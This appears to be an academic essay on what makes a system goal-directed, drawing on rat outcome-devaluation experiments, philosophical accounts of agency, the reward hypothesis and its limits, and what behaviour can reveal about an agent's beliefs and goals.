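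Some rats do that. In the experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learnt which of two levers to press for sugar pellets when a particular signal came on. Rats that had been ill after eating the pellets ate fewer of them, but when pressing produced no food, they still pressed as much as healthy rats, and mostly on the correct lever. They pressed less than the healthy rats only once pressing produced pellets again.

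A more complicated experiment shows that the test needs careful interpretation. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence to get water. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the rest did the reverse. In one further session, the same sequence earned sugar water. Immediately afterwards, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water.

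The two groups had worked at similar rates for the sugar, performing the first action 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute and the second 6.9 and 6.5 times. The next day they spent 30 minutes with the lever and chain but got nothing to drink. The groups didn't differ reliably in how often they performed the first action, but the rats with the immediate injection performed the second much less often than the others (F(1, 14) = 11.9, where the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level is about 4.6).

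Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action was goal-directed, although the first experiment alone might suggest that it was a habit and that the second action was goal-directed. Their evidence is a second experiment in which every rat had the immediate injection. Half of the rats then tasted the sugar water again before the test, and they performed the first action less often than rats that had tasted only plain water. The extra taste made no difference to the second action. Balleine and colleagues think that the second action, which came just before the reward, depended partly on a Pavlovian process, in which expecting a reward prompts an animal to act without any belief about what the action achieves. The first action depended on how good the rat had found the sugar when it last drank it. So a rat may have to discover that it no longer likes something before its desire changes.

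### The belief and desire criteria

In *Actions and Habits*, Dickinson and Pérez (2018) draw two criteria for goal-directed action from this research. The desire criterion requires the action to depend on a desire for its outcome, which experimenters test by changing the outcome's value. The belief criterion requires the effect of that change to depend on the relation between the action and the outcome. Adams and Dickinson's free pellets helped to test for belief, because all their rats had come to dislike a food they used to get in the box, but only some had come to dislike the food that pressing produced.

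An animal can seem to be pursuing food and still fail the belief criterion. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecks at a light because the light has always come before food. The experimenters then make each peck cancel the food. The pecking dies out, so food follows the light again, which makes the pigeon resume pecking, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food when it held back should have made it peck less.

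Habits and goal-directed control can also contribute to the same action. Dickinson and Pérez hold that the two systems run in parallel and their effects add up. Lecture slides titled *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson's later remark that some lever pressing in the early experiments continued after the food was devalued, and that he and Adams suspected it was habitual. So a rat may press partly from habit and partly to get food.

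Researchers now often describe the goal-directed system with a formula from reinforcement learning, which Liljeholm (2021) gives in *Agency and goal-directed choice*:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · [r(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and r(s′) is the reward there. The last term adds the value of the best next action a′, which γ discounts because it comes later. Liljeholm matches r to the desire in a folk-psychological explanation and, more loosely, the probabilities to the belief about means.

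For a single step, this is the expected utility formula. Suppose one press in ten produces a pellet worth 10 to the rat, so pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the pellet's value falls to −5, a rat that stores the probability and the reward separately can work out that pressing is now worth −0.5. A rat acting from habit has stored only the 1, and needs new experience to change it. A modeller who saw only the training could describe both rats as maximising expected utility. After devaluation, the habitual rat works for food that it won't eat. The modeller could suppose that this rat enjoys pressing, but then it is odd that the rat presses less when the pellets return.

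The type of training also affects which kind of control develops. On a ratio schedule, each press has the same chance n of producing food, so the food rate Y rises in proportion to the pressing rate B:

Y = nB

On an interval schedule, food becomes available again only after some time, much as a flower refills with nectar. Perez and Dickinson give a common formula for this case:

Y = B / (tB + a)

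where t is the interval and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. If t is one minute and a is 1, then 10 presses a minute earn about 0.91 pellets and 20 presses earn about 0.95. Rats that learn with one lever on an interval schedule tend to keep pressing after devaluation, whereas rats on a ratio schedule press less. This difference remains when experimenters give both groups the same chance of food per press. Perez and Dickinson suggest that rats learn what pressing achieves by noticing how closely the food rate follows their own rate of pressing. If so, the interval rats lack a strong belief about the lever, even though an observer who calculated the probability of food per press would assign both groups the same number.

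### A thermostat that chills the room

In *Representation and Agency* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a similar distinction for AI systems. He calls a system "outcome-directed" if its behaviour alone shows that it tends to reach certain outcomes. He calls it goal-directed only if it also uses real internal representations to produce that behaviour.

A thermostat is a good test case. It switches on a heater whenever the room is colder than the temperature on its dial. If someone opens a window, the heater runs until the room is warm again, so the thermostat is outcome-directed. Suppose an electrician connects its output to a cooler by mistake. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches on the cooler, which makes the room colder still, and leaves it running for as long as the room stays below the set temperature.

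The thermostat does quite well on a crude version of the desire criterion. If a room is at 18 degrees and someone turns the dial down from 20 to 15, the thermostat immediately stops heating, without any new learning. It fails the belief criterion because nothing in it represents what its switch does. It is less clear whether the dial setting represents a desired temperature. Ward (2026), in *Directive Representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what makes a state that shapes a system's actions count as a representation, and finds existing answers inadequate.

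A person with a wrongly wired heater would also make the room colder at first, but would turn the heater off after noticing the cold air. The test should therefore give the system a chance to learn. An engineer could build a thermostat that recorded how the temperature changed each time it turned the heater on or off, and reversed its rule when necessary. This device would represent, in a very limited way, how its actions affect the room, so there would be a stronger case for saying that it has a goal than there is for an ordinary thermostat.

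Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, describes natural agents as feedback control systems that make informed decisions about how best to pursue their goals in the current situation, and monitor whether what they are doing works. This excludes the thermostat, which monitors the temperature but not the success of its heating. Tomasello explains that such agents exist because no organism can be born prepared for everything that might happen to it. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he suggests that AI researchers could learn from the increasingly complex types of agent that evolved on the way to human beings.

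### Goals that undermine one another

Dennett's intentional stance and other accounts that attribute goals based on behaviour apply only when the behaviour makes some sense as a whole. If a robot repeatedly made progress towards an outcome and then undid it, an observer would have no basis for saying what the robot was trying to achieve. These accounts therefore require some coherence among an agent's goals.

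On Shea's alternative, a system's representations don't have to fit together before they can have meanings. A courier could contain separate, accurate representations of a fast delivery and a low battery bill, and be good at working out how to achieve either. But it might head for the motorway to save time, turn back at the next junction to save power, and then turn round again, never getting anywhere even though each turn serves one of its goals.

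Shea concludes that accounts based on inner representations must add a requirement that follows automatically from the other accounts. An agent needs mechanisms that keep its goals from undermining one another, usually by trading them off in a fairly stable way. He gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants their friends' respect. Holding back for the sake of respect at one moment and gorging the next would be self-defeating. Shea adds that this risk grows as agents become more sophisticated, because they can pursue one goal in more ways that undermine another.

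Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, since people are often quite incoherent. This seems right, because the indecisive courier is a bad agent but still more of an agent than the thermostat. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), he also recommends that engineers who want to build agents give them better mechanisms for unity of purpose.

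A utility function describes stable trade-offs. If the courier always gave up a minute to save the same amount of power, its choices would be much easier to fit into one preference ordering. Shea's argument therefore restores part of the rational choice model, but it implies that an agent needs inner mechanisms to achieve stable trade-offs.

### Profiles of agency

If these mechanisms come in degrees, asking whether something is an agent at all may be unhelpful. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). A system can be strong on one and weak on another. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, has very little efficacy but may score highly on the other four.

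Dung divides goal-directedness into two levels. The lower level is close to Dennett's view. All living things have some of it, and so does a chess program, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking out any state. The higher level requires an agent to represent outcomes and, separately, what its actions lead to. Devaluation experiments test for these separate representations.

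Even a system at the higher level may not act for reasons. Patrick Butlin argues that a reinforcement learning system acts for reasons if it uses a model of what its actions lead to. Dung replies that this shows only goal-directed control, and suggests that acting for reasons may also require an agent to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. By that standard, a machine could calculate expected utilities from its own beliefs and desires and still lack something that folk psychology attributes to people.

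Chai and Railton think seven capacities work together to let a system pursue a goal over time. The table applies them to the thermostat and to a courier that plans its routes and learns from its trips.

| Capacity | Thermostat | Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Registers the temperature | Registers its position and the available roads |
| Goal-directedness | Has a set temperature | Has a destination and a cost for each minute |
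| Expectation | None | Estimates how long each route will take |
| Decision-making | Follows a fixed rule | Picks the fastest route |
| Planning and self-monitoring | None | Works out a series of turns and checks its progress |
| Learning | None | Revises its estimates after a slow trip |
| Autonomy | Runs unattended | Drives unattended to places a dispatcher chooses |

Chai and Railton attribute only the most basic form of agency to a motion-sensitive light switch. They rate the agency of a robot vacuum cleaner somewhat higher if it learns a map of the room and starts up when it detects dust. They see little reason to deny that such a robot is an agent, as long as we keep its limitations in mind.

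A profile of capacities is more informative than a verdict, but it doesn't show which capacities matter most. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies one as essential, the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. The thermostat lacks this ability, and a rat may have it but not use it when pressing a lever from habit.

Liljeholm objects that a good mechanism for calculating the value of actions isn't enough for goal-directedness, because the agent's options must also lead to different outcomes. Suppose one lever usually gives food and another usually gives water. To an animal that is equally hungry and thirsty, this pair may be worth no more than two levers that both give the same mixture of food and water. But after a large meal, only an animal with the first pair can choose to get mainly water. Liljeholm calls the difference between the outcomes of an agent's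 actions "instrumental divergence". In an experiment with gambling games, a model that treated this divergence as a reward in itself predicted people's choices better than models that counted only money. Instrumental divergence is a helpful addition, though it measures the agent's opportunities and not its inner workings.

### Is the test itself about behaviour?

A defender of the choice-pattern view can accept all the rat experiments, because the experimenters changed the circumstances and counted lever presses without looking inside the rats. They therefore learned more about what rats do. Heyes and Dickinson more or less agree. They argue that evolution can make an animal's behaviour look rational in its normal surroundings, so the only way to identify behaviour that depends on beliefs and desires is to study it where the normal relations between actions and outcomes no longer hold.

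Thoma also counts hypothetical choices, so on this view the two kinds of rat have different preferences even before anyone spoils the pellets, because only one of them would stop pressing if they were spoiled. Similarly, the ordinary thermostat and the one that can reverse its rule would behave differently with a cooler. Inner mechanisms may then matter only because they determine what the agent would do. Some theorems also support this reply by showing that, under certain conditions, an agent's model of the world can be recovered from its behaviour.

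One objection to this view imagines a courier that follows a lookup table with an entry for every possible road closure and cancelled order. It passes every test that the planner passes. Those who think that mechanisms matter must either grant that it has goals or claim that it lacks them although no test of its behaviour could reveal this. But with only 20 roads that might each be open or closed, the table would need over a million entries for every pair of starting point and destination. In practice, then, an agent that copes well with many unfamiliar changes very probably represents outcomes in some way, so behavioural tests are good evidence of mechanisms even if goals depend on those mechanisms.

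This inference is less safe for language models because, unlike rats, they have been trained on text that describes how people and animals respond to all sorts of events, including devaluation. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, raise this problem for psychiatric studies of AI. GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read a story about a traumatic event, but they would also rise if the model were only continuing the text in a likely way. Similarly, a model that stops choosing a food after reading that the food made it ill may be following a familiar story. Schulz and Scheuber therefore ask for states that result from what happens to the machine itself, and for experiments on its internal workings.

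Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural and representational evidence. They told a language model to reach a square in a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. Its moves alone don't show whether it valued the key, expected a door or merely associated keys with success.

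Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and its target, and some of the model's next moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this map. If the map puts the model in the wrong place, researchers can check whether a bad move would have been sensible from there. But information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, so the best evidence that the model uses the map would come from changing the map and seeing whether the moves change to match.

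Knowing an agent's inner mechanisms won't always settle what it believes or wants. *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* examines scientific models of decision-making and concludes that a state like intention can be matched to the processes they describe in several ways. Mechanisms still affect what happens when someone alters the agent itself. If an engineer changes the destination stored in the planning courier, it will work out a new route from wherever it is. The courier with the enormous table has no stored destination to change, so the engineer would have to rewrite its entries one by one.

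## Whether every goal can be written as a utility function

An engineer who gives a courier robot a destination must also decide how it should compare trips that end elsewhere, finish late or cost too much. Decision theory makes such comparisons with a utility function. The simplest way to turn a goal into a utility function is to assign 1 to every outcome in which the agent achieves the goal and 0 to every other outcome. Expected utility is then the probability of success. This works fairly well for chess, because a player mostly wants to win.

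A utility function that measures only whether a goal is achieved works badly for a courier whose goal is to deliver ten parcels by noon. If a landslide cuts off one address, every outcome still possible has a utility of 0, so the courier has no reason to deliver the other nine parcels. It would also use a whole battery, or drive across somebody's garden, to raise its chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent, because the function gives no weight to anything else.

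In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) make the same objection with a hungry monkey, a familiar example in AI planning. Outcomes in which the monkey gets bananas differ in how long it takes, how good the bananas are and whether the monkey slips on a peel. Many of these outcomes are worse than some in which it gets no bananas. A monkey that considers only whether it gets bananas will therefore often choose badly, even though its choices are perfectly rational under the 1-or-0 utility function.

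### Other things equal

Wellman and Doyle propose that a goal is a preference with other things equal. Let x describe everything apart from the goal g that the agent cares about. Then g is a goal if, for every x that is possible both with and without g,

(g, x) ≽ (not g, x)

In words, achieving g is at least as good as not achieving it when the two outcomes are otherwise the same. The monkey can have the goal of getting bananas and still prefer an ordinary afternoon without them to bananas and a broken leg, because those two outcomes differ in more than bananas.

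What counts as a goal then depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Someone may like wearing a raincoat in the rain but dislike it otherwise. If the description treats rain as a separate fact, neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal. One can fix this by restricting the goal to rainy days or by finding a more basic goal, such as staying dry.

The definition can also be used in reverse to derive preferences from a list of goals, but these preferences may leave some outcomes unranked. Suppose the courier wants to deliver on time and to keep its battery above half. Other things equal, achieving both is best and achieving neither is worst. The two goals don't determine whether it is better to deliver on time with a flat battery or late with a full one. A designer who awards 3 points for punctuality and 2 for the battery adds a trade-off that neither goal contains. Dastani and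 van der Torre, in *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, prove that certain agents with beliefs and desires act as if they maximise the set of goals they achieve, but these agents start with a complete order of priority among their desires.

Wellman and Doyle leave it to theories of intention, such as Cohen and Levesque's, to explain the commitment that goals involve. So even a complete set of trade-offs would capture only what makes a goal desirable.

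### Stopping at good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon uses two-valued functions to divide options into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. For example, someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon calls this "satisficing", which means searching until an option meets the agent's level of aspiration and then stopping.

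A seller would rather get $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are good enough, but she may have to answer each offer before she sees the next. Simon shows that if she knows how likely each offer is, she can calculate the lowest price she should accept, which equals the price she can expect if she waits. Suppose she has three days, and each day brings one offer of $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000, all equally likely. On the last day she must take whatever she is offered, so her expected price is $16,000. On the second day she should therefore refuse $12,000 and accept the other two, which gives her an expected price of (16,000 + 16,000 + 20,000) / 3, or about $17,333. So on the first day she should accept only $20,000. If she sets her aspiration levels this way, satisficing also maximises her expected price.

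Simon argues that real sellers rarely know the probabilities. A seller can still start with a high price and adjust it in response to offers, without calculating anything. Settling for a good enough option can also greatly reduce the calculation needed in other problems. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ ways to play sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, but found that a player who looks for a clearly winning position, rather than the best one, could get by with examining fewer than 100 lines of play.

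A satisficer's choices can depend on the order of the options. Our seller accepts whichever offer comes first, $16,000 or $25,000. A ranking of prices alone can't explain both choices, so to describe her as a maximiser, a theorist has to include the disadvantages of waiting and what she knew at the time. This may be possible, but the resulting utility function is much more complicated than her goal.

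### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, designers usually express a goal as rewards that the agent receives step by step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of such rewards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning, so two reward functions mean the same if they rank behaviour in the same order. In these terms, the reward hypothesis is that the language of rewards can express every goal.

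It is easy to show that some goals can be written as utility functions. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) notes that if the goal is to follow a particular policy that needs no memory and involves no chance, a designer can give the agent +1 whenever it follows the policy and −1 otherwise. But the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state, so the agent has nothing left to work out.

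Such a reward is also hard to combine with others. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that might want either a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, or the big piece and a small pink one. Averaging the best route for each goal could send the rat straight to the big piece without collecting either small one. A rat that combined the goals first would plan a route to all three pieces.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, avoid this problem by defining goals without mentioning any environment. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries between them. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it leads to are always at least as good as the other's.

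If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function u represents them. A designer could then reward each step with the amount by which it raises u. However, that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and a limited agent may be unable to compute it. Researchers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that one exists exactly when the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The utility of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is then

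u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. The fifth axiom requires that putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t). A step can therefore make what follows matter less, but can't reverse which continuation is better. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

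### Turning the same way twice

An everyday goal can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the courier passes two junctions, and reaches the second whichever way it turns at the first. Its goal is to turn the same way both times. Let a and b be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and let c and d be the corresponding rewards at the second.

| First turn | Second turn | Total reward |
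|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | a + c |
| Right | Right | b + d |
| Left | Right | a + d |
| Right | Left | b + c |

The two matching trips together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two mismatched trips. But if each matching trip earned more than each mismatched one, the matching trips would earn more in total. So no choice of a, b, c and d can represent the goal.

Discounting the second reward doesn't help, even if the discount depends on the first turn. Left-left still beats left-right only if c is greater than d, while right-right beats right-left only if d is greater than c.

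Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the reverse of this task, in which the agent must act differently in two states. They show that any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do.

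Abel and colleagues also tested how common such goals are. For each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions, they picked 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies best. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could do this for some of the sets. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies aren't much like the goals people have, so these results don't show how often a designer would face the problem. But the researchers give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

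### Giving the courier a memory

Recording the first turn in the courier's state solves the problem, because "at the second junction, having turned left" and "at the second junction, having turned right" become different states. The designer can assign 1 to turning left in the first state and to turning right in the second, and 0 to everything else, so both matching trips earn 1 and both mismatched trips earn 0.

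Researchers often supply this kind of memory with a reward machine. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that this is a small program that changes state when certain events occur and issues rewards as it does so. The agent chooses its action based on both the state of the world and the state of the machine. A reward that depended on the past then depends only on these two current states, so *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes such a machine as keeping just enough memory to restore an ordinary Markov reward.

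The extra work of keeping a record is a larger problem. On a longer route, the number of possible records would double with each junction if the courier recorded every turn. For this goal the courier needs only three records: all left so far, all right so far, or mixed. But someone has to know which facts are worth recording, and the agent may have to learn what to do at each junction separately for each record.

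Some goals need more memory than a finite machine has. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that ordinary reward machines can't handle tasks that involve counting, and introduces a more expressive kind. For instance, an ordinary machine couldn't check whether a courier has returned as many crates as it collected if the number of crates has no limit. The state could even include the agent's whole history, but then some utility function would fit almost any behaviour, and we might learn very little from the translation.

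### A budget for tolls

Memory doesn't help with goals that break the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal can break this axiom when an agent has to maximise one quantity while keeping the expected value of another within a limit.

Suppose the bridge takes 20 minutes and costs £2, and the ring road takes 30 minutes and is free. The courier's owner wants the shortest expected time, provided the expected toll is at most £1 a trip. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives an average of 25 minutes and £1. But whatever rewards the owner assigns to the two routes, the expected reward for tossing the coin is the average of the two, so always taking one of the routes will have an expected reward at least as high.

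The owner ranks the ring road above the bridge because always taking the bridge exceeds the budget. If we mix each option half and half with the ring road, the order reverses, because the mixture with the bridge meets the budget and is faster. This violates independence, which requires the order to stay the same.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concludes that no single reward can represent goals of this kind, but accepts that having several goals is not itself a problem. A fixed function can combine them, and if their importance depends on the circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. The owner may also have misdescribed the goal. If the owner cares about the actual toll bill each month, a utility function over whole months can represent that, and the courier only needs to remember what it has spent. The difficulty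 remains if the owner really cares about the expected toll.

### A cycle of trades

A defender of the axioms can reply that a goal that breaks them is defective. The best-known argument for this is the money pump, which is most convincing for transitivity. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and would pay £1 each time to swap her ticket for one she prefers. She starts with a ticket to Amsterdam.

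1. She pays £1 to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok.
2. She pays £1 to swap Bangkok for Cardiff.
3. She pays £1 to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam.

She now has her original ticket and £3 less, and a dealer can begin again. Levine, like Thoma, suggests that such losses could eliminate inconsistency.

This depends on somebody offering the trades, and a traveller who foresaw the whole series could stop after the second swap. But she would then have to keep Cardiff when she could pay just £1 to swap it for Amsterdam, which she prefers. She can protect herself only by acting against one of her preferences, which is a good reason to think something is wrong with them.

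### Preferences with gaps

The argument is weaker for completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Completeness allows indifference, such as being equally happy with an apple or a banana. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this from having no preference at all, as people may when they try to compare justice with mercy.

A small improvement to one option can help distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences. Suppose a woman can't rank a job in Oslo at £50,000 against a job in Lisbon with a better climate. If she were indifferent, another £100 a year would make her prefer Oslo. If she still can't rank them, her preferences are incomplete.

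A dealer might try to exploit this gap by offering her two swaps. She starts with the Oslo job at £50,100 and swaps it for Lisbon, since she doesn't prefer either. Then she swaps Lisbon for Oslo at £50,000, again without going against any preference, and has lost £100 a year.

Elliott Thornley, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), argues that such an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Oslo at £50,100, the woman therefore refuses Oslo at £50,000 and stays in Lisbon. Unlike the traveller, she doesn't have to act against a preference, because she has none between Lisbon and either version of the Oslo job. Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), also rejects the inference that an AI system must act as if it maximises expected utility to avoid exploitation.

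The woman now acts as if she ranks Lisbon above Oslo at £50,000, so a critic might answer that the rule fills the gap in her ranking. But if she had never had the higher offer, she could have swapped Lisbon for Oslo at £50,000. No complete and transitive ranking of the three jobs allows both this swap and her earlier one. Since she was willing to give up Oslo at £50,100 for Lisbon, such a ranking must place Lisbon at least as high as Oslo at £50,100, and therefore above Oslo at £50,000. To describe her as a maximiser, one has to add what she has turned down to the description of each job, much as the courier's state had to include its first turn.

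Thornley seems right that avoiding this kind of loss doesn't require complete preferences. This matters for goals because, as Wellman and Doyle showed, a list of goals usually leaves gaps in an agent's preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that an agent can't compare. A designer can fill the gaps by choosing trade-offs, but they may not be the trade-offs of the person who holds the goals.

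An agent with gaps in its preferences still needs a way to choose. Simon suggests setting a minimum for each feature that matters, such as a job's salary and climate, and looking for an option that meets them all. If both jobs qualify, the woman can take the first one she is offered without deciding how much salary a warmer winter is worth.

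## What behaviour can reveal about goals and beliefs

When the courier robot takes the bridge, an observer can infer what it believes only by assuming what it wants. The bridge route takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 50 if it is closed, while the ring road always takes 30. Ignoring ties, the choice reveals something different under each assumed goal in the table.

| If the courier wants to | its credence that the bridge is open must be |
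|---|---|
| Minimise its expected minutes | above 2/3 |
| Arrive within 25 minutes | above 0 |
| Spend as long as possible on the road | below 2/3 |

A courier with a 25-minute deadline should take the bridge even if it is nearly sure that the bridge is closed, because taking the ring road would certainly make it late.

Revealed preference theory relies on the fact that an observer who sees more choices can exclude some explanations. Suppose roadworks change the ring road's travel time, x. A courier that minimises expected minutes takes the bridge when 50 − 30p is less than x, so if it switches to the bridge once x rises above 26, its credence p is 0.8. If it switches at 25, its credence could be 5/6. But a courier with a 25-minute deadline would also switch at 25, whatever its credence (as long as this isn't 0). The observer can tell the two apart by slowing the bridge route as well. If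 that route takes 26 minutes even when the bridge is open, and the ring road takes 40, the courier that minimises minutes still takes the bridge. The courier with the deadline will be late either way, so it has no reason to prefer the bridge.

### One set of choices, two sets of beliefs

In Savage's theorem, consistent preferences among acts determine a unique set of probabilities only if each outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. Otherwise, more than one combination of probabilities and utilities may explain an agent's choices, however many we observe.

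Suppose the bridge closes mainly on public holidays, when customers are in less of a hurry. Courier A has a credence of 0.8 that the bridge is open and regards every minute the trip takes as equally bad. Courier B has a credence of only 0.5, but regards each minute as four times as bad when the bridge is open.

| | Credence that the bridge is open | Cost of a minute if open | Cost of a minute if closed | Expected cost of the bridge | Expected cost of the ring road |
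|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier A | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Courier B | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 65 | 75 |

Courier B's expected costs are 2.5 times courier A's, and this would be true of any other route too. So the two will always make the same choices, however many routes the observer adds. In general, for any positive numbers k(S),

Σ p(S) · u(A, S) = Σ [p(S) / k(S)] · [k(S) · u(A, S)]

so one can always lower the probability of a state and raise the utilities in it to compensate. (One then rescales the new probabilities to add up to 1, which doesn't affect any choice.)

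Economists call utilities like courier B's state-dependent. Savage's axioms allow them, because the axioms only require an agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and courier B always prefers fewer minutes. Its utilities are excluded only by the convention that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If courier B's software stores a probability of 0.5, an observer who follows this convention will get its belief wrong.

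Lyle Zynda made a related point in 2000 about the form that beliefs take. Instead of a credence p, one can ascribe to the agent a degree of belief 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. Courier A's credences of 0.8 and 0.2 become 8.2 and 2.8. These don't behave like probabilities, because they add up to 11 while certainty is 10. But if the courier subtracts 1 from each number and divides by 9 before weighing its options, it makes the same choices. On the choice-pattern view, the two descriptions differ only in notation. Those who think credences are real states of mind need evidence other than choices to show that an agent has credences and not Zynda's degrees of belief.

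### Goals and mistakes

These couriers always choose well, given what they want and believe. Agents that make mistakes are harder to interpret. *Goal-directedness*, a post from a project on how to define the term, gives the example of a wasp caught in a sugar-water trap. The hypothesis that the wasp wanted to be in the trap predicts its behaviour better than the hypothesis that it wanted sugar. Similarly, a weak chess player who usually loses may seem to be trying to lose.

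The post's remedy is to include the agent's limits in the explanation, such as how many positions a chess player can examine or what an animal can't tell apart. Suppose sweet berries are worth 2 to an animal and poisonous ones −100. If one berry in fifty is poisonous and the animal can't tell which, the average berry is worth −0.04, so the animal is better off avoiding them all. An observer who overlooked this limit might conclude that the animal dislikes sweet berries.

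However, an observer who can choose the limits as well as the goal has far more freedom. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's biases. The observer is assumed to know the environment and the person's whole policy already, so watching for longer won't help. Every reward function is still compatible with that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the policy regardless. As a result, whatever an AI system meant to serve the person does, there is a reward function it can't rule out by which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible amount.

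We might try to choose the simplest pair, as scientists often do with theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Here are four pairs for a courier that always takes the fastest route.

| | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Chooses the route with the most reward | Minus one for each minute |
| Reversed | Chooses the route with the least reward | Plus one for each minute |
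| Greedy | Takes the action with the most immediate reward | One for each turn the courier in fact makes, and nothing for any other |
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and takes the fastest route | Always zero |

The greedy and indifferent pairs explain nothing, but they are nearly as simple as a pair can be. Applying a planner to its reward yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Turning a program for the policy into either the greedy or the indifferent pair takes only a few more lines. The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, because it adds only two minus signs.

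The sensible pair may be as simple as any of the others for a well-designed robot, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex for people. It would have to specify, for example, how much the last digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for goods, and why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also contain judgements that nobody can infer from the policy alone. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument for the other one. This argument is plausible but isn't a proof, because nobody has formally defined a sensible pair. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. But a goal and its opposite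 are almost equally simple, which is enough to show that simplicity can't identify what an agent wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about when someone has acted irrationally, so they must already share some such assumptions. Lewis's platitudes seem to be a good example. Karl's behaviour fits the explanation that he opens his umbrella to get wet, and Lewis needs the platitudes to rule that explanation out.

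### A utility function for everything

It can also be too easy to fit a utility function to an agent without ascribing any mistakes to it. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function over whole histories. One such function assigns 1 to the histories in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to all others. The same construction works for any deterministic policy. So if we know only that a robot maximises some utility function over histories, we can't infer anything about what it will do.

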